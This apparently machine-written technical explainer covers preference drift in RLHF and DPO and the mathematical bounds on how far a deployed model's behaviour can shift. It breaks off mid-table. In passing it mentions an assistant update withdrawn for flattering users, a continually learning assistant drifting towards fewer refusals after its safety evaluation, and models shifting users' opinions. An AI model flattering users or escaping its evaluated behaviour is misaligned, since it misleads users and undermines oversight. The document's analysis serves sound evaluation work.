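# Limiting how much a deployed AI system's behaviour changes when people's preferences shift

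## What preference drift is and what a limit on behaviour change means

Preference drift is change over time in the preferences people express through the feedback or written statements of values that guide an AI model. Developers of AI assistants release a model, gather more judgements, train a new version and release that. By then the judges may be different people, or the same people may have changed their minds, and the new version will behave differently partly for that reason. A limit on behaviour change caps how much the model's behaviour can change in response to such shifts. Statisticians, reinforcement-learning researchers, regulators and moral philosophers have each worked on part of this problem, mostly under other names.

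Suppose a company retrains its assistant every three months. Between retrainings, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) stay fixed, whatever users type. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. People's preferences can drift at any time, but the changes affect the model only at the next retraining.

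### From comparisons to behaviour

The standard way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. First, developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. Next, they collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people to pick the better one, since choosing between two answers is usually easier than writing an ideal one. Finally, they adjust the model so that it produces more of the kind of answer people picked.

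In one comparison in PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements, models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the rater chose that answer. In 2017 the first answer would have been correct, and a rater might well have chosen it.

To turn choices into something a computer can maximise, developers train a reward model, which gives each response a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

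P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula depends only on the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). A gap of 0 gives a preference probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so if 60% of judgements favour A, the odds are 1.5 and the gap is 0.41. Adding ten points to both rewards leaves the gap unchanged, so comparisons cannot show how good a response is in absolute terms, as Liu and colleagues point out. The reward model is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Developers tune it to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

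The last stage uses the rewards to change the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the model gives each possible response to each prompt. Maximising reward alone tends to go wrong, because the reward model is imperfect and training will find and exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood after the first stage:

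average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and the KL weight β sets how strongly the expression penalises that difference. The policy that maximises this expression multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results by a constant Z so that they add up to 1.

A low β can turn a narrow majority among the judges into a near-certain choice by the model. In an invented example, the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, and 60% of judgements favour A. With β at 1, the best policy gives A 60% of the time, which matches the split among the judges. With β at 0.5 the figure is 69%, and with β at 0.1 it is 98%.

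Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They solved the formula for the best policy backwards, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log(policy(y) / reference(y)) + β log Z

The Z term is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels out of the gap between their rewards. Putting that gap into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy alone. Developers can then train the policy directly to make the recorded choices probable, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO is simpler to run, but its ideal solution is the same as before for the same preferences and the same β, so it offers no extra protection against drift.

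Both methods also assume that rewards stay constant. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that training therefore treats a real change of opinion as label noise and gives old judgements as much weight as new ones. Their own variant, non-stationary DPO, gives older judgements less weight.

### Five sources of drift

Son and colleagues attribute changes in preferences to new information, a changed audience and social influence. A developer who wants to limit the effect on a model needs to consider a few more causes, because the sensible response depends on the cause.

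The simplest cause of preference drift is a change in who rates the responses. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. They then fine-tuned seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups and used another language model to score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. A company can therefore change its assistant's behaviour by moving its rating work to another contractor, even if nobody's preferences have changed. The effects were consistent across models but small, and effects on one quality did not extend to the other.

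People's own answers also change over time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the cases were repeated across sessions. Participants changed their answer to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved harder trade-offs. Some seemed to have simplified their way of deciding, while others answered more or less erratically. Because two weeks is a short time, these changes probably reflect temporary fluctuation more than lasting changes of conviction. A limit that damped the fluctuation would do little harm, but it would also slow the response to a considered change of mind, and the choices alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

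Drift can also come from the developer. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the constitution of its model Claude, a document that, according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), "directly shapes Claude's behavior". On 29 October 2026 OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised its specification around five values, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that most of the style rules had gone. A few people can decide on changes like these and bring them into training within one update, even when no outside rater's opinions have changed.

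The assistant may itself change the views of the people who judge it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites some evidence of this. In one randomised experiment, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's own views on policy questions. In another study, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. If these people later rate answers for the next version of the assistant, the previous version will have influenced their feedback.

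The measurement can also change while preferences stay the same. Ali and colleagues found that training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, while training on the same ratings converted to a two-way choice reduced it by only 0.198. When they settled disagreements by majority vote instead of keeping every rating, the reduction was only 0.158. Both differences are larger than the 0.035 difference between training on women's feedback and training on men's. The two-way scale left out neutral ratings, so part of its effect may come from lost data. Even so, redesigning the rating form may change the model's behaviour more than replacing the raters.

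### Measuring the change, and bounding it

Limiting how much a model's behaviour changes requires a way to measure the change. One measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. If the old model gives answer A 50% of the time and the new one gives it 70% of the time, with B making up the rest, the distance is 0.2. The distance ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no responses in common.

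KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability for each response and averages these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. In the same example it is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.5), or about 0.082. Swapping old and new gives 0.087, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It also has no upper limit, and becomes infinite if the new model gives a response that the old one never gave.

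Total variation and KL divergence can rank the same changes very differently. Total variation is 0.01 both when a response's probability rises from 50% under the old model to 51% under the new one and when it rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. KL divergence is about eighty times larger in the second case, where the response has become eleven times as common. A developer would most want to notice the second change if the response is dangerous.

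By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses this bound to argue that preference training that stays near its reference policy approximately preserves what a model has stored, but warns that a real model can overshoot the ideal policy if training runs too long. Both measures apply to one prompt at a time, so their average over many prompts can be tiny even when behaviour on a few of them has completely reversed.

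A sensitivity bound ties the change in the model to the change in the people:

distance between policies ≤ L × distance between populations

The number L is the largest possible ratio of the change in the model's behaviour to the change in people's preferences. Suppose both changes are measured by total variation distance. If L is 2 and a tenth of the judgements change, the probability of any behaviour can change by at most 20 percentage points, though the actual change may be much smaller. If L is 0, the model ignores its feedback.

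The invented case with two responses shows where L comes from. When the judges went from an even split to 60% for A, the policy with β at 0.5 went from choosing A 50% of the time to 69%, so a 10-point shift in preferences moved the policy 19 points. The smallest L that covers every possible shift in that example is 2. With β at 0.1, the smallest L is 10, so the bound for the same shift is 10 × 0.1 = 1. That bound is useless because total variation cannot exceed 1.

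Mathematicians usually prove such bounds for real training objectives one stage at a time. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) contains a bound for the step from rewards to policy. If two ideal policies have the same reference policy and KL weight β but different rewards, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they assign to any response is at most 2/β times the largest difference between the rewards. Here L is 2/β, so doubling β halves L. A guarantee for the whole path from people to policy also requires a bound for the step from people to rewards.

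### Small change, good performance and recovery

People who ask for a "stable" or "robust" model may mean quite different things. A sensitivity bound ensures that the new policy stays close to the old one, but it does not ensure that either policy is good.

Performing well under change is a separate aim from limiting how much behaviour changes. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) pursues good performance by minimising the worst-case loss over all data distributions within a chosen total variation distance of the training distribution. It addresses shifts in the prompts that users send, though a developer could apply the same idea to shifts in preferences. The method does not keep successive versions of a model close together. A model retrained every week on the latest majority opinion might please its users throughout, even if its behaviour changes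 sharply from week to week.

Another possible meaning is return to a stable state after a disturbance. Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of a user and a personal assistant, suddenly shifted the values that would serve the users best, and counted the steps until average utility was back at 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer the more strongly the assistants pulled users towards their past values. The pairs recovered by adapting to the new conditions, and going back to their old behaviour would have left them worse off, so "return" here refers to utility rather than behaviour.

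A limit on change can also apply to people's preferences instead of the model's behaviour. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes "bounded influence", a cap on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences compared with some baseline, such as a human tutor in education. This cap protects people from the model's influence but doesn't limit how much the model itself changes, so a completely frozen model could violate it for years while one that changes drastically at every update could stay within it.

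### Why people want a limit, and why it should not be zero

The most ordinary reason to limit behaviour change is predictability. Businesses build products on an assistant and individuals form habits around it, and an update can disrupt both. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model flatter users.

A second reason to limit change is that a safety evaluation describes the model that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that learns continuously from its users. Some users push back when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate purposes. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it becomes less likely to refuse over thousands of conversations, without any attack, and the original evaluation no longer describes it. The initiative proposes "drift bounds", which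 would keep a deployed model within a measurable distance of its evaluated state and trigger a new evaluation if it moves outside that distance. Periodic retraining causes the same problem in larger, less frequent steps. A bound lets some old results carry over. For example, if the old version refused 99% of a set of dangerous requests, and the new version's average total variation from it on those requests is at most 0.01, the new version must refuse at least 98%.

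By the same arithmetic, the limit also makes the system harder to capture. If L is 2, a group that controls 5% of the judgements, whether because it organised or because its members click more often, can move any behaviour by at most 10 percentage points.

Such a limit might rarely restrict the change from a single round of training. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on contested topics such as abortion, and found that three common preference-training methods, run on two popular datasets, barely changed those stances after the initial fine-tuning. Neither dataset was meant to record a shift in public opinion, so this is weak evidence about rounds in which opinion has shifted. The group effects that Ali and colleagues measured were also modest. The case for a limit rests more on small changes that add up over many updates, and on the occasional update that goes badly wrong.

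A limit of zero would be a mistake. As the South African example shows, a model that never changed would go on naming the wrong president, and it would also miss changes in people's values. In the mathematical model of Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between its estimate of the user's values and the real ones at each step. If those values move at a steady speed v, the gap widens until the correction at each step, λ times the gap, equals v, so the gap settles at v/λ. With a speed of 0.002 per step, the drift setting in their simulations, a λ of 0.1 leaves a gap of 0.02 and a λ of 0.01 leaves one of 0.2. As λ approaches zero, the gap grows without limit, and the assistant gives help suited to values the user no longer holds.

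This result assumes that each group has a best set of values and gains by moving towards it, as in the simulated world. That assumption has to be defended, because neither condition is guaranteed when real preferences drift. Tomašev and colleagues allow that resisting a social process can be a moral necessity. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, treats the task as deciding which values to preserve and which to update. A cap on distance doesn't settle that question, because it restricts an overdue correction as much as an organised campaign.

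## How a change in the feedback population changes the reward model

Feedback reaches a model's behaviour through the reward model, where a small change in who gives the feedback can reverse which of two responses scores higher. Take an invented feedback population with two groups. Members of group A prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability 0.9, and members of group B with probability 0.2. If A supplies 45% of the judgements, the preference probability for response 1 is

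0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.515

By the next retraining, A's share has fallen to 40%, and the same sum gives 0.480. Although nobody has changed their mind, the reward gap in favour of response 1 goes from +0.060 to −0.080, so response 2 now has the higher reward. The order switches when A's share drops below three sevenths, or about 42.9%.

The reward gap is the log-odds, or logit, of the preference probability p, which has slope 1/(p(1 − p)). The slope is about 4 near an even split, which is why a fall of 0.035 in p lowered the gap by 0.14. It rises to 11 at p = 0.9 and 101 at p = 0.99. One extra percentage point of agreement adds 0.04 to the gap when p rises from 50% to 51%, but 0.70 when it rises from 98% to 99%. Rewards are therefore most sensitive where people nearly all agree, although a small change in p can reverse the order of two responses only where people are almost evenly split.

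Developers have to estimate p from a sample. With 1,000 judgements of this one pair in each round, the difference between the two estimates would have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so a real fall of 3.5 points would be hard to tell from chance. Most datasets have far fewer judgements per pair. Ali and colleagues, for example, had about three raters for each response. Training a reward model on many prompts reduces this problem by pooling information across them, but pooling also lets a change in judgements about one pair alter the scores of others.

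### What a single score leaves out

Both groups in the example have clear preferences, with a reward gap of +2.20 for group A and −1.39 for group B, so the near-zero pooled gap of +0.060 describes neither group. *MiCRo* (2025) argues that a single reward function systematically underfits a mixed population, and uses a mixture of Bradley-Terry models instead. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that existing reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting the models to favour a particular group's views did not fix this.

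Which response wins can depend on how the developer pools the feedback. If the developer averages the two groups' reward gaps instead of counting their choices together, the average is +0.23 with A at 45% and +0.05 with A at 40%, so response 1 stays ahead. Averaging this way requires knowing which judgements came from which group. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no estimator in a broad standard class can reliably recover how much their reward gaps vary. In the example, the pooled choices would look the same if the groups had kept their shares and A's members had become slightly less likely to choose response 1, at 0.82 instead of 0.9.

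A developer who knows the groups can hold their weights constant. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) does something similar for a leaderboard of models. It adjusts each model's score for the rater's age, ethnicity and political group, then reweights the groups to match the census. In the example, fixing A's weight at 45% would remove the whole change, but a real change of opinion within either group would still affect the reward model. Someone still has to choose the groups and their weights, and the correction can't account for unrecorded traits.

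Majority voting makes the reward model more sensitive to changes in A's share. Suppose five randomly chosen people judge the pair each time and only the majority verdict enters training. Response 1 wins the majority in 52.8% of cases when A's share is 45%, and in 46.3% when it is 40%, so a 3.5-point shift becomes a 6.6-point one. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that standard preference training treats a 3-to-2 vote exactly like a 5-to-0 vote. Their method estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives contested pairs less weight, though never less than half the maximum. This helps with careless mistakes, but it relies on each comparison having one true answer, so where two groups really disagree, the method may treat the smaller group as unreliable.

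### Strong preferences and comparisons nobody made

The sensitivity of near-unanimous preferences matters most when a reward model has to predict a comparison that is missing from its data. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied this case. Suppose people compare response X with Z, and Z with Y, but never X with Y. Bradley-Terry gaps add up, so the model fills in the missing one:

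gap(X, Y) = gap(X, Z) + gap(Z, Y)

In their example, people prefer X to Z 99% of the time and Z to Y 2% of the time. Two models train on these data and each misses the first figure slightly, one learning 99.99% and the other 98.01%. On the reward scale those are gaps of 9.2 and 3.9. Adding the gap of −3.9 between Z and Y leaves 5.3 in one model and almost nothing in the other. The first model therefore predicts that people prefer X to Y 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts an even split. (The paper prints 96% for the first prediction, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

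Their first theorem generalises the example to any model in which the preference probability depends smoothly and symmetrically on the difference between two scores, and rises from 0 to 1 as that difference grows. In any such model, the inferred probability can change arbitrarily many times faster than one of the probabilities behind it, as that probability approaches 0 or 1. By their formula for the Bradley-Terry model, the inferred probability changes more than twice as fast in about 7% of all possible combinations of probabilities, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3%. The shares may be higher for safety preferences, because real preferences are not spread evenly over the range and one would expect near-unanimity in the clearest safety cases.

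To see whether trained language models behave this way, Xu and Kankanhalli invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on datasets where the first animal was preferred to the second 99% of the time, and varied how often the second was preferred to the third from 0 to 100% in five-point steps. No example compared the first with the third. They trained each model three times and then asked it for its choice 200 times. The learned preferences sometimes jumped from near 0 to near 1 after a comparatively small change in the data. Some jumps fell outside the regions where the theory predicts sensitivity, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to existing biases in the model and difficulties in training. The experiment is good evidence that DPO can react abruptly, but these exceptions make it weaker evidence for their theorem's explanation.

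They conclude that developers must either accept this sensitivity or deliberately weaken strong preferences. They also recommend asking people to rank three or more responses at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to such rankings, and their second theorem shows that its sensitive region is always smaller than Bradley-Terry's. For M = 2, it is at most 56% as large.

The comparison slightly favours rankings because it sets the probability of a whole ranking against the probability of a single choice. Plackett-Luce scores imply the same pairwise probabilities as Bradley-Terry scores, so a given set of scores is no more stable when it comes from rankings. Rankings help in practice because people who rank X, Y and Z together compare X with Y directly, so the model no longer has to infer that preference from two extreme ones. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a separate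 advantage: identifying the mix of preferences in a varied population requires rankings of at least three options, not just pairwise choices. Longer rankings cost more to collect.

### A bound for linear reward models

When every judgement favours the same response, the logit is infinite, so no finite reward gap fits best. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) solved this problem by penalising large weights (regularisation) when estimating the values of simulated annotators from only 20 comparisons each. Regularisation also makes it possible to prove a limit on how much a reward model can change.

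Suppose the reward is linear, r = θ · φ, where φ is a fixed list of numbers describing a response (its features) and θ is the list of weights that training chooses. Training minimises

average loss over the judgements + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖²

The loss on a judgement is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, and λ is the regularisation strength. Let G be the maximum length of this loss's gradient on any single judgement. In the Bradley-Terry model, G is at most the largest distance between the features of two responses that people compare.

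Now let the population shift by a total variation distance of τ. At the old best weights, the gradient of the old objective is zero. The shift takes away a fraction τ of the judgements and puts others in their place. Each removed judgement contributed a gradient of length G at most, and so does each new one, so the average gradient at the old weights changes by at most 2Gτ. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards in every direction, and the gradient grows by at least λ for each unit of distance from the minimum. The new best weights must therefore lie close to the old ones:

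‖θ_new − θ_old‖ ≤ 2Gτ/λ

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) proves the special case in which one of n records changes. In that case, τ is 1/n and G is 1, so the weights change by at most 2/(nλ). Multiplying that limit by the distance between two responses' features gives a bound on the change in their reward gap.

To apply this to groups A and B, let the two responses differ by 1 in a single feature. Then θ equals the reward gap, G is 1 and τ is 0.035.

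| Regularisation strength λ | Gap with A at 45% | Gap with A at 40% | Actual change | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.060 | −0.080 | 0.140 | none |
| 0.1 | +0.043 | −0.057 | 0.100 | 0.70 |
| 1 | +0.012 | −0.016 | 0.028 | 0.07 |

The worst-case bound is several times larger than the real change. More importantly, the preferred response switches at every value of λ. Regularisation shrinks both gaps towards zero but does not prevent the change of sign. It also weakens strong preferences, as Xu and Kankanhalli describe. If 99% of judgements favour a response, a λ of 0.1 cuts the reward gap from 4.6 to 1.6, and the model then predicts only 83% agreement.

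In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of stability argument to the policy, again assuming that rewards are linear in fixed features. They show that the learned policy's shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts. However, they define stability in terms of swapping one prompt for another and treat the true rewards as known, so the result applies more to changes in what users ask than to changes in what judges prefer.

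### Why the bound fails for deep networks, and what can replace it

A real reward model learns its features along with its weights, so its loss is no longer guaranteed to curve upward around a single minimum. Two training runs on the same data can end with quite different parameters, even though the bound would allow no difference with τ at 0.

Differences of this kind are common. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that, in every application it examined, models with equally good test scores could behave differently under stress tests because of arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the random steps of training. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data. They disagreed more on unfamiliar data, especially if their underlying language models had been trained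 from different seeds, and this disagreement carried over to the policies trained on them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model five times with different seeds and reports a variance of 0.072 on a test of subtle preference differences, compared with 0.008 for five runs with the same seed.

If a developer compares one model trained on feedback from last quarter's judges with one trained on feedback from this quarter's, the difference may come mostly from the random seed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses a better design, with three language models trained at eleven mixture proportions of the training data, using three seeds throughout. The typical spread between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 on the paper's agreement score, depending on the model and the training method. An effect of the mixture has to be distinguishable from that spread. This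 design measures how sensitive training is to the shifts tested, and the results may not hold for other shifts.

Even for deep networks, differential privacy guarantees that changing one training record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, for a chosen ε. It does this by adding random noise to training. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) applies it only to the reward model, and the protection carries over to any later training that uses that reward model. In a test with the small model Gemma-2B-IT, this worked better than earlier private methods at every privacy level considered. Because one person usually contributes many labels, *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues for protecting all of a person's labels together.

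Such a guarantee limits one person's influence but gives almost no protection against a shift in the population, because the exponents add up across the changed judgements. If ε is 1 and 5% of 100,000 judgements change, the permitted factor is e^5000.

Stopping training early also limits how much a model can change. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) flip a fraction of the preference labels at random and analyse training that ends while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. If the preferred and rejected cases are well separated and the dataset is large, the error stays near zero until the fraction approaches one half. With less separation, the model needs many more examples to withstand the same noise. A change in the feedback population is harder to withstand than random flips because it can shift all the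 judgements on a topic in the same direction.

Developers can also trace the effect of individual judgements. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how much each label changes a reward model's error on a small validation set. These estimates depend on the examples in that set, so a developer worried about medical advice, for example, would need to include examples of it.

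### When two votes decide the order

Influence estimates of this sort have shown that removing a few preferences can change some rankings. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. They estimated each vote's effect on the difference between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and recomputed the ranking exactly. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top.

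Both votes were upsets, with the second-ranked version losing to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In a Bradley-Terry model, the less likely a result is under the fitted scores, the more it shifts them. This is also why a few dissenters have so much influence when nearly everyone else agrees.

The leading scores must have been almost equal for two votes to reverse their order, much as in the example with groups A and B. This is compatible with a stability bound, which limits how far scores move but doesn't guarantee that their order stays the same. Other rankings were more robust. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements (2.7%). Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and better questions explain the difference. MT-bench also ranks only six models, which may leave larger gaps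 between their scores.

If a company used a crowdsourced ranking to choose between two close candidates for release, a couple of odd votes could change its decision. The remedy is to treat close scores as a tie.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Some judgements may not express a stable preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person in the PRISM data who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The paper also examines PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed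 by more than 30 points.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators also changes the feedback population. PluriHarms annotators never rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency indirectly. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings. When they split the annotators at the median of this ratio, the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average. Dropping the other half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

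Next they simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. The paper's headline result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Its appendix compares filtered panels with panels drawn from everyone, and counts 17 flips when only the consistent half was used and 11 when only the inconsistent half was used. Together these make 28, or about 18.6% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, so the headline figure seems to include both. The filter alone seems to have flipped 17 verdicts, or about 11%, which is still a lot for a step that many teams would regard as routine cleaning.

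It is less clear whether the filter removes noise. It counts a person who rates every privacy prompt at 80 as consistent and a person who finds some privacy prompts harmless and others grave as inconsistent, even if the second person has thought harder about them. The filter may partly select for raters who are strict about every prompt on a topic, which would also help explain why the consistent half gave higher ratings. *PluriHarms* (2026) notes that its sample is limited to English prompts and annotators in the United States, and that they rated prompts instead of a model's answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

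They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency. A developer who applied the filter in one round of training but not the next could noticeably shift the harm ratings without changing the results of any demographic check on the feedback population.

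## How a change in reward changes the policy, and what regularisation guarantees

In the invented example with two groups of judges, group A's share of the judgements fell from 45% to 40%, and the reward gap in favour of response 1 went from +0.060 to −0.080. How much the model's behaviour changes depends on how training turns rewards into a policy. A policy that always gives the highest-scoring response would switch from always giving response 1 to always giving response 2. If training penalises departures from a reference policy, the change is gradual, and a developer can calculate an upper limit on it.

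### Why the best response can jump

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) explains the sudden switch for a model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A token's value is the total reward the model can collect by choosing it and then continuing as well as possible. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight in that total by d, a number below 1.

Values respond smoothly to rewards. Suppose no reward changes by more than ε, and let M be the largest resulting change in any value. A token's value is its immediate reward plus d times the best value available at the next step. The immediate reward changes by at most ε and the rest by at most dM, so M ≤ ε + dM, which gives

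M ≤ ε / (1 − d)

The choice of token is less stable. A token whose value exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2M remains the best, but if two tokens tie for the highest value, the slightest change can decide between them. To prove this, Xu adds a small amount to the value of one of the tied tokens and works backwards to the rewards that would produce the new values. Those rewards differ from the old ones by at most 1 + d times the amount added, so an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch the policy.

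Choosing at random among equally good tokens doesn't help, because the policy stops doing so as soon as one becomes better than the rest. If m tokens tie and each has a probability of 1/m, breaking the tie in favour of one token moves the policy by a total variation distance of (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two tokens and 0.9 for ten.

Exact ties are common when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because many different texts reach the same correct answer. Feedback from people rarely produces exact ties, but contested questions produce near-ties like the one between responses 1 and 2. Xu points out that developers can use this sensitivity on purpose. In one experiment, Aggarwal and Welleck reduced the reward for a correct answer by 0.0003 for each token that the model's reasoning was over or under a requested length. The model learned to keep to the length and still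 answered more questions correctly than a baseline with a hard token limit.

Xu's remedy for unwanted jumps is entropy regularisation, a bonus for spreading probability over more tokens. If α is the weight of the bonus, the best policy gives each token a probability proportional to exp(value/α). Xu proves that this policy is Lipschitz continuous in the rewards, meaning that its change is at most a constant times theirs:

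total variation ≤ ε / (2α(1 − d))

Doubling α halves the limit, but it also makes the policy choose lower-value tokens more often. Xu warns that these can include subtly wrong or fabricated content if the reward model doesn't penalise it enough.

Xu also ran perturbation experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a model that handles both images and text. Training used prompts about safety, human values and general matters, with a separate reward model for each. Two versions were trained on the same data in the same proportions, but the second used a slightly modified safety reward model. A third version used the first one's reward models but left out about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both changes led to large differences on safety and human-value benchmarks outside the training data.

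These results fit the theory but don't test it closely. Xu doesn't state how much the modified reward model's scores changed, and acknowledges that the theory hasn't been systematically tested empirically. The comparison also seems to use only one training run per version, so random seeds may explain part of the differences. Training included a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001, and normalised the rewards of the eight responses sampled for each prompt. Such normalisation usually divides by the spread of the rewards, which can turn a tiny difference between near-equal responses into a large one.

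### The bound for a KL penalty

An entropy bonus pulls the policy towards equal probabilities, while the KL penalty in RLHF pulls it towards the reference policy. The two have the same effect when the reference policy is uniform. For one prompt, if π(y) is the probability of response y, training with a KL penalty maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / reference(y))

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must leave the total unchanged. The derivative r(y) − β log(π(y)/reference(y)) − β must therefore be the same for every response, which gives the formula from the first section:

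π(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation in full. The formula is much older than RLHF. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory work in the 2000s.

Now suppose the next round of training changes the rewards, none of them by more than ε, and keeps the same reference policy and β. Take any set of responses, such as all refusals, and compare its probability with that of all other responses. The new rewards multiply each response's weight by something between exp(−ε/β) and exp(ε/β), so the odds of a refusal change by a factor of at most exp(2ε/β). On the log-odds scale, that is a shift of at most 2ε/β. A shift of a given size changes a probability most when it runs from just below even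 odds to equally far above them, and working out that case gives

total variation ≤ tanh(ε / (2β))

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x), is almost equal to x when x is small and levels off at 1 as x grows. The bound is therefore about ε/(2β) for small changes, and it never exceeds the largest possible distance. *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (2023) proves the underlying inequality for probability distributions in general.

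KL divergence has a similar bound. The logarithms of the ratios between new and old probabilities all lie in an interval of width 2ε/β. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random quantities, then limits the KL divergence, in either direction, to one eighth of the squared width:

KL ≤ ε² / (2β²)

The first section's bound on individual log ratios would allow an interval twice as wide, and so a KL divergence four times as large. *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (2019) gives a similarly tighter bound for the exponential mechanism, a privacy method that chooses its outputs using a formula of the same form.

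Adding a constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged, so ε only needs to be half the largest change in the reward gap between any two responses. In the example with groups A and B, the gap changed by 0.140, so ε is 0.070. With a uniform reference policy, the probability of response 1 changes as follows:

| KL weight β | A at 45% | A at 40% | Change in points | Bound in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
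| no penalty | 100% | 0% | 100 | 100 |
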